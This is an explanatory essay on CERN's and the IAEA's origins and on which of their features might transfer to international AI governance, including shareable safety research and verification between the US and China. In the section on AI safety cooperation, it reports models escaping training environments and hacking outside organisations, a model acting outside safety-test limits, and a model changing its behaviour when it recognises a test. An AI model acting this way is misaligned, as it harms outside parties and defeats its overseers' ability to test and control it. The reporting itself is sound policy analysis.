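# What CERN and the IAEA did, and which of their features could work for governing AI

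## What the two organisations are and why they are proposed as models for AI

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. A group of mainly European governments jointly funds and runs it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, promotes the civil use of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states are not using it to make weapons. Both date from the 1950s. Over the last decade, scientists, company heads and politicians have repeatedly proposed one or the other as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI), usually under the labels "CERN for AI" and "IAEA for AI".

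CERN runs particle accelerators and does no inspections, while the IAEA inspects, advises and trains but does no weapons research. Neither has a monopoly in its field, since physicists in the United States and Japan have built their own accelerators and states decide for themselves which reactors to build.

### Two institutions of the 1950s

CERN's best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring so that physicists can study what comes out. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories spent a decade designing and building it. CERN exists chiefly to supply equipment on that scale, which is too expensive for any one country.

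CERN grew out of the effort to rebuild European science after the Second World War. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint laboratory in December 1949, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, took up the proposal the following year. Eleven governments set up a provisional council in 1952. In 1953, twelve governments signed a convention that limited the laboratory to non-military research. CERN came into existence in September 1954, once enough of them had ratified the convention.

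The IAEA was created after a more ambitious plan failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a worldwide monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much more modest agency that would spread civil nuclear technology and guard against its military use. Eighty-one nations approved the agency's statute in October 1956, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, and the IAEA opened in July 1957.

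Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" in which states would share in the technology's benefits if they accepted a mechanism to ensure that they used it for nothing else. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military uses. The United States was claiming leadership of the field as well as managing a danger.

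Inspection became central to the agency's work only with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. The treaty allows five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, the measures the agency uses to check that nobody is using nuclear material and facilities for weapons. Safeguards developed slowly. The agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors more information and wider access, came in 1997, forty years after the agency was founded. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reports that critics of an IAEA for AI cite these dates to argue that an AI body that took as long to acquire its powers would acquire them too late.

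### Why material is the hard part of a bomb

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled in about a millionth of a second.

Very few materials can be used to make a nuclear bomb, and none occurs naturally in a usable form. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and typically to about 90 per cent for weapons. The two forms are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so an enrichment plant has to pass uranium gas through a long series of fast-spinning centrifuges,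 each of which separates them only slightly. The other main bomb material, plutonium, forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To extract it, a state has to dissolve intensely radioactive spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically behind heavy shielding.

The principles of a simple bomb are widely known, but the uranium or plutonium it needs is hard to produce. More than four-fifths of the money that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, went to the two sites that produced these materials. Nuclear inspection is possible because a state cannot build a bomb without such material, which is physical, scarce and radioactive, so inspectors can weigh it and seal it. Their main difficulty is that centrifuges that make reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material.

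### Compute, training and model weights

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

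People compare advanced chips with enriched uranium because training a frontier model takes so much compute that only a few organisations can do it. The comparison is useful but limited. A kilogram of enriched uranium does not make the next kilogram cheaper, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and run the model without repeating the training. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time, while uranium's critical mass is set by physics. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

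### Who proposed the models

The CERN comparison began as a complaint that AI was moving too slowly. The psychologist Gary Marcus made an early version of it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here’s How to Move It Forward*, published in the New York Times in July 2017. He argued that university laboratories were too small and industrial ones too intent on quick results. He looked "with envy" at CERN and asked for an international mission to teach machines to read, preferably as a public good "rather than the property of a privileged few" (reprinted in the blog post *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm*, 2017). Machines have since learned to read without such a mission, so that part of the case no longer applies, but most later versions share his worry about ownership.

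Proposals for an AI watchdog are older. Maas and Villalobos list a 2013 paper by Wilson, who wanted a treaty on emerging technologies with a panel of experts. If the panel found reasonable grounds for concern about a line of research, states would have had to regulate or suspend it. In 2019 Nindler proposed an agency modelled closely on the IAEA, with a mission statement borrowed from it. The new agency was to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity". In 2021 Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, whose main red lines were to be lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that might prove impossible to contain.

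These papers had few readers, but the idea became famous in spring 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of the AI company OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Watson's *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, which argues against the plan, says the OpenAI founders wanted the body to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. These powers would go well beyond those of the IAEA, which checks what states do with nuclear material but cannot forbid a state to switch on a reactor.

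In the dispute that followed, people from AI tended to favour the comparison while people from the nuclear field warned against it, judging by the names that CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, lists on each side. That pattern partly persists. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cited nuclear weapons among the global risks that the world has already learned to govern, and Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). But the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, opposed global control of AI in an interview with RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026).

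### Four institutions under two labels

Much of the argument is at cross purposes, because the two labels cover at least four different institutions.

In its simplest sense, "CERN for AI" means a shared research laboratory, but proposals for one differ. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wants collaborators to share data and knowledge freely. LAION, an open-source AI group, has asked the United States and its allies for a publicly overseen facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Ho and colleagues want a laboratory for safety research only, with restricted membership and compartmentalised information, because researchers with deep access to a company's model could copy it or learn how to replicate it. Kettmaier (2026) argues in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* that a European CERN for AI is above all infrastructure,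 and that the important question is who owns and governs it.

Some writers propose a single permitted project for the most advanced AI. Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and a global moratorium would stop everyone else from training systems with more than a set amount of compute. The precedent for this is the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, not CERN, which never tried to stop anyone from building an accelerator. Daniel Dewey proposed a joint project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, explicitly linked it to the Baruch Plan, and conceded that it might be politically intractable.

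"IAEA for AI" most naturally suggests an inspectorate, a body that checks whether states or companies keep to limits they have agreed. Proposals for those limits vary widely. They may be safety standards for large models, or they may amount to a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping the advance of dangerous capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. An inspectorate cannot settle this choice, because it needs a rule to inspect against. The IAEA got its most important rule from a separate treaty eleven years after it opened.

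A standards body writes common rules and helps governments apply them, but may not inspect data centres itself. The usual precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, though the IAEA also does this kind of work. Ian Stewart, a critic of copying the agency's safeguards, thinks AI has more to learn from its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are.

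### The typologies of 2023

Two papers from 2023 sorted these proposals by function. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and grouped them into seven models.

| Model | What such a body does | Where CERN or the IAEA comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Assesses the evidence for policymakers, as the UN climate panel does | Neither |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum in which to agree on principles | Neither |
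| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules | The IAEA as a regulatory body |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitors and limits a dangerous technology | IAEA safeguards |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives early warning and coordinates the response | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| International joint research | Pools money and talent for a common project | CERN |
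| Distribution of benefits or access | Shares a technology with those who lack it | The IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel |

The IAEA appears in four of the seven rows, so a call to copy it is not very informative unless the person making it specifies which part to copy.

Ho and colleagues, several of them employees of AI companies, narrowed the options to four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, for which the IAEA is one of several precedents, would set standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, would conduct safety research. The paper identifies a serious difficulty with each. The Commission's assessments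 may become politicised, and the Governance Organization's standards may lag behind the technology. The Collaborative may spread dangerous models by sharing powerful ones, and the Safety Project may draw safety researchers away from the companies doing the risky work.

Both papers date from just after ChatGPT's release, when many people thought a new world body was a realistic possibility. Later work has tended to split the problem further. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts several overlapping institutions rather than a single agency, and the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* describes building blocks, such as red lines, emergency response and benefit sharing, that designers could combine in various ways.

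### Is the comparison any use?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by a political scientist at Uppsala University, is the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison. It covers 43 works, which Hatz found through keyword searches of the preprint server arXiv, two scholarly databases and the open web, and by following up reference lists. Each work is chiefly about AI risk or governance and draws explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only called for existing treaties to cover military AI.

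Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. Some look at the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the collapse of the Baruch Plan. Others deal with security strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation, which they model on the licensing of nuclear power stations. Writers on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic, while most of those who discuss an IAEA for AI stress the limits of the model.

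Hatz mainly argues that an analogy can be useful even where the domains differ, because authors use it for purposes that do not require a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from rushing to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. It can also provide warnings, such as the Soviet view of the Baruch Plan as a way to entrench American dominance. Finally, it makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since governments did once debate handing the most dangerous technology of the day to an international authority.

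This is a convincing defence of the literature, but it offers less to someone designing an institution. The sample consists of works by people who already thought nuclear history was worth drawing on, so it can show what they use the analogy for, but not that policy improves as a result. The third purpose is also weak support for any particular plan, because the fact that serious people considered international control in 1946 is no evidence that it could have worked.

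The standard objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Kaushik and Korda write that regulating AI indiscriminately would be "akin to regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". Afina and Lewis (2023) likewise argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the technologies are too different for the model to work well.

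The objection is decisive against a body that tries to govern AI as a whole. But the IAEA monitors particular materials and facilities, not all of fission, and an AI body could similarly confine itself to very large training runs or frontier models. Nuclear technology had no self-evident line between peaceful and dangerous use either. Röhrlich points out that states settled the line by negotiation, and that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where it lay.

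This reply only partly answers the objection. Uranium enriched to 5 per cent can fuel a power station but not a bomb, so negotiators at least had a physical scale to argue over. With a general-purpose model, the same weights may help one user design a drug and another design a poison. Ho and colleagues add that frontier models from a year earlier are already outdated and widely available, so any threshold would need constant revision. The objection therefore rules out some features but not others, and each has to be examined separately.

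### The transfer test

One way to do this is the transfer test, which consists of three questions about any feature of CERN or the IAEA: what the organisation did, what condition made the arrangement work, and whether that condition holds for AI. The second question is the hardest to answer with confidence, because the nuclear age happened once and nobody can rerun it with one circumstance changed. Zaidi and Dafoe, who appear in Hatz's survey, call this an n=1 problem.

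CERN's simplest feature is cost sharing. Its member governments jointly paid for accelerators that their physicists used together. This worked because each government wanted access to such a machine, none could build an equal one alone, and no company would build one, since there is no market for particle collisions.

The condition holds only partly for AI. A university or a small state cannot afford a data centre of the size LAION has in mind, so it has good reason to pool its money with others. The United States and China do not need partners to pay for one. Most leading AI laboratories are in those two countries, as Chatham House notes, and the research of large technology firms has far outpaced what public bodies can do. Chips are also modular. Half a data centre can train somewhat smaller models perfectly well, whereas half a collider is useless, so even a middle power can start alone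 and expand. Cost-sharing could therefore bring together countries and researchers who are shut out of frontier AI, but it gives the two leading powers very little reason to join them.

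## Choosing research that rival states can share

Before European governments could share the cost of a laboratory, they had to agree on what it would study. The subject had to be important enough to fund, but not one that each government would rather pursue alone. CERN's founders chose high-energy physics, which studies the particles produced in very energetic collisions. They left out nuclear reactors, although governments cared about nuclear physics largely because of reactors and bombs.

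### A neighbour of atomic energy

In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), Kowarski, a physicist who had helped plan the laboratory, describes the project as the meeting of two groups with different needs. He writes that physicists needed bigger machines. A new accelerator in California had begun to produce discoveries in 1947, but around 1950 no European country was willing to pay to keep up. Politicians wanted joint projects that would make European unity tangible. Some of the physicists already knew how to deal with diplomats from serving as experts to the UN commission on the control of atomic energy, where the Baruch Plan failed.

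Nuclear physics suited both groups, and governments would readily spend money on atomic energy, but it also "invited security-mindedness and separatism". The solution was to choose a field that avoided "the taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough to fission for joint successes to help each country's own nuclear programme. High-energy physics was the obvious "close but distinct neighbour". A country whose physicists and engineers had trained on a large accelerator would have more skilled people for its reactors, but it would not learn how to build a reactor from the collisions themselves.

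The choice emerged over about a year. De Broglie's proposal, sent as a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949, did not mention nuclear physics. Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read the message aloud and brought up nuclear physics in his own speech. By June 1950, according to Kowarski, the physicists had recognised high-energy physics as the best candidate. That December, participants at a meeting in Geneva openly called for a large accelerator.

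Kowarski wrote this after CERN's main accelerator had started up, so his account may make the reasoning look tidier than it was at the time. Later historians broadly confirm his account. The Shells and Pebbles essay *CERN*, by a historian of European science, says that the founders benefited from public enthusiasm for the atom but avoided nuclear energy research, because its military and industrial uses made it too sensitive for governments to share.

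### Rabi in Florence

The American physicist Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate, gave the idea its first official backing. In June 1950, as a member of the US delegation to UNESCO's general conference in Florence, he proposed a resolution authorising UNESCO to help set up regional research centres in fields too large for any one country. He had the State Department's permission and had already talked to European physicists. The resolution named no field, but according to *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004), Rabi mentioned physics, biology and computing, with accelerators as the first priority.

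European physicists welcomed the proposal mainly because it came from an American. They took Rabi's speech as a sign that the United States would not obstruct a European nuclear laboratory. In the late 1940s few people distinguished high-energy physics from the rest of nuclear research, and American secrecy rules restricted what physicists could tell each other. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 weakened the case for those rules by ending the American monopoly on nuclear weapons.

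Many of them thought Rabi was also proposing a reactor. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities had founded together. It had a large accelerator under construction and a research reactor that started up that August. Rabi repeatedly insisted that he wanted only the accelerator. He argued that a reactor would wreck the collaboration because people associated reactors with atomic power. Each government would put its national interest first and try to keep or obtain a privileged nuclear relationship with the United States rather than pool its resources with its neighbours. He wanted Europe to copy Brookhaven's organisation, in which rival institutions shared big equipment.

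*CERN's Early History Revisited* (Krige, 2005) gives a further reason for the choice of field. The French were actively promoting a reactor, and a laboratory with one would necessarily have excluded West Germany, where Allied law had banned reactor construction and applied nuclear physics since 1946.

### What the United States wanted from it

Krige argues more broadly that CERN served American foreign policy. In May 1950 a State Department panel that included Rabi reported that the United States had proven itself strong at applying scientific discoveries. On this view, it needed a strong Europe to supply it with basic science. The need was pressing because President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. Europeans could meanwhile carry on with unclassified research.

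A joint laboratory also fitted American plans for West Germany, whose economy Washington wanted to revive as a barrier to communism without reviving German militarism. At CERN, German physicists could return to the forefront of physics in an intergovernmental body that did no military research. Finally, Krige suggests that CERN could be a base for informal intelligence gathering, since visiting Americans would learn what others were doing. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Krige's evidence is the State Department panel's view that scientific exchange in general let Americans discreetly judge what foreign colleagues could do. That shows that officials valued such contacts, but not that anyone supported CERN for this purpose or used it this way.

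Herwig Schopper, a former director general of CERN, objected in *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005) that the initiative had been European. He points out that physicists such as Edoardo Amaldi and Pierre Auger had already proposed a European centre, as had politicians gathered by the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont. Rabi's declaration essentially summarised their efforts, and Rabi then "bowed out", in his own words, because it was to be a European affair. Schopper also gives Rabi a more personal motive, to make some peaceful compensation for the bomb. Krige answered that he had not been trying to award credit, only to place CERN within the State Department's plans for Europe.

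The two accounts are compatible. Europeans wanted the laboratory and did the work, and the United States, which dominated the field, had its own reasons for letting them. People who cite CERN as proof that science unites rivals can easily overlook those reasons. UNESCO invited all its European members to the founding conference in December 1951, and no Eastern European country responded. Yugoslavia did join CERN, but it had broken with Moscow. Bringing together countries that had recently been at war was a considerable achievement, but nearly all of them were by then on the same side of the Cold War or neutral. CERN exchanged visits and results with Soviet scientists early on, but the Soviet Union was not a founding member.

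### The fusion study group of 1958

Four years after CERN opened, its managers tried to move into fusion research, a field much closer to energy and weapons. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) reconstructs the attempt from CERN's archives and British government files. The attempt is the best available test of the founders' reasoning.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun or a hydrogen bomb. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret since the early 1950s. In 1958 they released some of their results for that September's UN conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of the atom. The results were disappointing. A fusion reactor has to hold a gas at more than a hundred million degrees, and Britain's leading machine, ZETA, did this far less well than its builders had believed. Fusion scientists went back to theory, which made a laboratory for basic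 research a plausible partner.

CERN's own motive was to keep its engineers. Its main accelerator would be ready in about two years, and its managers were afraid that the people who had built it would then leave. Cornelis Bakker, the director general, and John Adams, the British accelerator expert in charge of construction, planned a joint study group with Euratom, the new atomic energy community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

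CERN's scientific advisers discussed the plan in May 1958. Werner Heisenberg, representing Germany, warned that the subject would require an expensive new machine. Patrick Blackett, representing Britain, said it went beyond basic research and might lead to patent disputes. Amaldi replied that the group could leave out practical applications, and the advisers agreed to go ahead.

On 20 June, however, the member states outside Euratom vetoed the proposal in CERN's Council. A week later the Council adopted a weaker British version. Under this version, the group could survey the field and make recommendations, but it would not do research or make binding decisions, and Euratom could only send observers. An adviser to the British delegation privately remarked that others might see the delegation's efforts as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest" in working together.

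The group met three times in Geneva between September 1958 and March 1959. Physicists came from CERN and from member states with relevant expertise. Euratom sent officials, and the US Atomic Energy Commission sent Amasa Bishop, who had led research in its formerly secret fusion programme. Kowarski attended for the European Nuclear Energy Agency, which had a wider membership than Euratom. In its report, the group recommended neither a joint laboratory nor a concentration of effort. CERN's directors then advised the Council to stay out of a field with commercial and strategic significance, and by the end of 1959 the Council had lost interest. Adams kept the meetings going until 1964, by which time he described the group as "a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds".

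Britain, the leading fusion power in Western Europe, had the most to lose from sharing. A week after the Council's decision, it signed a defence agreement with the United States that restored nuclear cooperation. It then built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, and appointed Adams as the first director. Hof concludes that British opposition to sharing expertise was the main obstacle.

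The case fits Rabi's prediction well. The organisation was the same, as were most of the countries and several of the people, but when the subject came closer to energy and weapons, the leading member held back and made a bilateral deal with Washington. But other things had changed too. Britain opposed Euratom for reasons that went beyond fusion, and was willing to accept a study group without Euratom. Scandinavian physicists feared that fusion would take money from high-energy physics. And nobody knew which fusion machine to build, whereas CERN's founders could ask for a particular kind of accelerator from the start. Kowarski thought this had mattered a great deal, because a huge machine excites people more than a worthy but vague aim does. Any of these differences might have stopped the plan even if fusion had been no closer to energy and weapons than CERN's earlier work.

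Fusion research also became shareable eventually. By 1970 Britain's atomic energy authority had concluded that the next experiments would need really large equipment and closer collaboration. Britain joined the European Community in 1973, and in 1983 a joint European machine, JET, began work at Culham itself. The country in the lead had not wanted to share research that was close to application, but rising costs and a change in alliances were enough to overcome that. This is only one case, but it also shows that modest cooperation can survive the failure of a joint programme, since the physicists went on exchanging reports and comparing their plans for six years.

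### Looking for AI's equivalent

CERN's founders chose research that every member wanted and that gave none of them a quick military or commercial lead. They could do so because a laboratory can own an accelerator without owning a reactor.

AI has no comparable field that rivals can share so easily, because the same chips can run safety experiments or train commercial and military models, and researchers who do one kind of work can usually do the other. The main candidate for shared research is AI safety, meaning work on making AI systems behave as intended and on limiting the damage when they do not. It has a strong claim to be useful to everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues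 that the United States would have an interest in China keeping control of such a system even without trusting China or sharing frontier models.

Incidents in 2026 showed that American and Chinese developers have the same problem controlling their models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic and Google models also compromised outside organisations, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the limits of a safety test.

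The nuclear precedent for this kind of sharing is from the Cold War rather than CERN. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, attribute this to both countries' wish to avoid accidental escalation and to the simplicity of the early devices, which could be explained without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety research also deals with the dangerous technology itself, so rivals can share only the safety measures they can explain without revealing sensitive details of their AI systems.

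### Useful to all, decisive for none?

Researchers from both countries have tried to identify such work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference in Singapore, introduced the label "areas of mutual interest" for findings that developers would share widely out of self-interest. A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They consider certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations suitable for cooperation, along with agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk. They compare such cooperation to that between Boeing and Airbus, which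 compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards.

People from these companies were able to agree on a list, which is significant. But the comparison with aircraft makers assumes that neither side minds if the other's product becomes safer. Airbus loses little when Boeing's planes become safer. A government that regards its rival's AI as a military threat may mind, because the rival can use a more reliable system more widely. The 2026 document also exempts sensitive intellectual property, which for a frontier company may include much of what it knows about its own models.

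Bucknall and colleagues set out four ways joint safety research could go wrong. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw. They judged research on verification and shared protocols to be easier for rivals to work on together than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. They reached these judgements by argument, without measuring what past collaborations had leaked, so the ranking is a starting point.

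The objection that safety work improves capabilities applies most clearly to methods for training models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. This can make the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful. Sharing such a method would make a rival's models more capable as well as safer.

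*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of capability that people can handle safely, while general AI research moves the frontier of what systems can do. A shared method is worth having if it extends the safe range by more than it moves the frontier. This test answers the concern about AI progress in general, but not a leading country's concern that its rival will benefit more, which Britain had in 1958. Tools that monitor a model from outside are easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues think that joint work on testing such tools avoids most of the risks of testing the models themselves, since researchers can check whether a monitoring tool works without learning how to build a better model.

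**Evaluation.** Testing what a model can do can produce techniques that are useful to anyone, even though measuring an ability does not create it, because evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Writing a good test of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons also takes knowledge that governments keep secret, and a precise score would give a would-be weapon-maker something to aim for.

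Rivals could more safely share work on whether tests can be trusted. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The 2026 Consensus reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, found so much of this behaviour in Claude 4.6 that it could not treat its test results as reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Every country that relies on testing has this problem, and solving it would reveal little about how to make a model more capable. Methods are also spreading without a formal agreement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are converging with American and British ones, although Chinese developers generally had not yet adopted such tests systematically.

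**Interpretability** research tries to work out, from a model's internal numbers, how the model arrives at its outputs. Bucknall and colleagues do not rank it, but it is the field of AI closest in character to high-energy physics. Much of it is basic science, and researchers can do it on open-weight models, whose weights are public, so nobody has to show a rival a secret system. The 2026 Consensus puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, close enough for many findings to apply to frontier models too. The risk is that an explanation of why a model fails may also show how to improve it. Fission was also basic science when physicists discovered it in 1938, and within seven years it had led to a bomb. Interpretability looks shareable now, but a sensible agreement would let the partners review that judgement.

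**Verification.** A state that signs an agreement on AI will want to confirm that the others are keeping it, for example by checking how much compute a training run used. Such a check confirms a claim already made, so it need not uncover new abilities in a model. The field is also young, so no country yet has a long lead to protect, and the fusion case suggests that this matters. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests while they were still enemies. Doing this research jointly also helps because each side is more likely to trust a device it helped to design.

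Joint research on verification carries practical risks. Designing a monitor for a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a partner could hide a weakness in the system to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. A more basic limitation is that verification research is only useful to a state that may want an agreement to verify. For this reason, Scher and colleagues place early verification work near the start of their plan, before the treaty that would depend on it.

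**Protocols.** Shared definitions and procedures, such as agreement on what counts as an AI incident, are the least risky item because they mostly record what everyone already knows. For the same reason, they are hardly research. They can also become political, since states use standards bodies to promote their own industries.

### How much the two leading powers would share

None of the safest candidates needs a laboratory like CERN. Verification research needs only modest equipment, and a good deal of safety research already crosses borders through ordinary publication. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The closest equivalent would be a shared cluster of chips for safety experiments, which Bucknall and colleagues compare to CERN because it would pool resources. They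 class it as infrastructure, one of the two harder areas, because the partners could use the same chips for other purposes. Joint use would, however, let each partner see roughly what the others were doing.

Official cooperation is much thinner. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither measure is a research programme. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that such a channel requires the two countries only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to have strategic trust (quoted in Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). A commentary in the Chinese business press, Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer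 Cooperation*, argues that the two countries should also work together on scientific research and technical standards, among other subjects.

Earlier that month three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or using the outputs of American models to train their own. China called the accusation groundless. Joint testing of frontier models would require the kind of access that Washington is now trying to restrict. Companies are a further difficulty, because they hold much of the relevant knowledge and, as Lim and Kok note, have no part in the proposed alert system. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competing laboratories would gain most by contributing complementary skills, and that working together would give each a stake in the others' safety. CERN's founders, however, never had to persuade a company to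 give up a commercial advantage. If safety has become a new front in the AI race, as *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) suggests, companies will have more reason to keep their best safety methods to themselves. The realistic starting point for the United States and China is therefore joint work on verification and the reliability of tests, with each country keeping its own laboratories and models.

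## Limiting a laboratory to civil, published research

The treaty that created CERN bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, because choosing a field that governments could share did not ensure that CERN would stay in it. A laboratory with large machines and good engineers can drift towards more applied work, and in 1958 CERN's managers tried to move it towards fusion. Both rules are obvious candidates for a CERN for AI.

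### Two founding texts

CERN has two founding texts, and people often credit the first with rules that appear only in the second. The mistake is easy to make because the acronym CERN comes from the French name of the council that the first text set up.

The Agreement of 15 February 1952 created a temporary council to plan a laboratory. Britain did not sign it but later joined CERN. The council was to organise joint study of high-energy particles and so contribute to "the progress of fundamental science" (CVCE, *Agreement constituting a Council of Representatives of European States*, 2013). It had eighteen months to look into equipment, costs and legal problems and to draft a convention for a permanent organisation. The Agreement has no clause on military work and no duty to publish. Its closest provision allowed a European state that had missed the founding conference to join if it agreed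 to exchange people and scientific information freely.

Under Article II of the Convention of 1 July 1953, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. The UK Foreign Office printed the text in *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960).

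| | Agreement of 15 February 1952 | Convention of 1 July 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 May 1952 to 29 September 1954 | Since 29 September 1954 |
| What it created | A temporary council to plan a laboratory | A permanent organisation to build and run one |
| Type of research | "Fundamental science" | Research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" |
| Military work | No clause | Banned |
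| Results | No duty to publish | Duty to publish |

"Fundamental" and "non-military" are separate limits. Research on power reactors can be non-military without being fundamental, and armed forces sometimes pay for fundamental research, as the US Navy did at many American universities after the Second World War. A laboratory bound only by the 1952 wording could have accepted such money.

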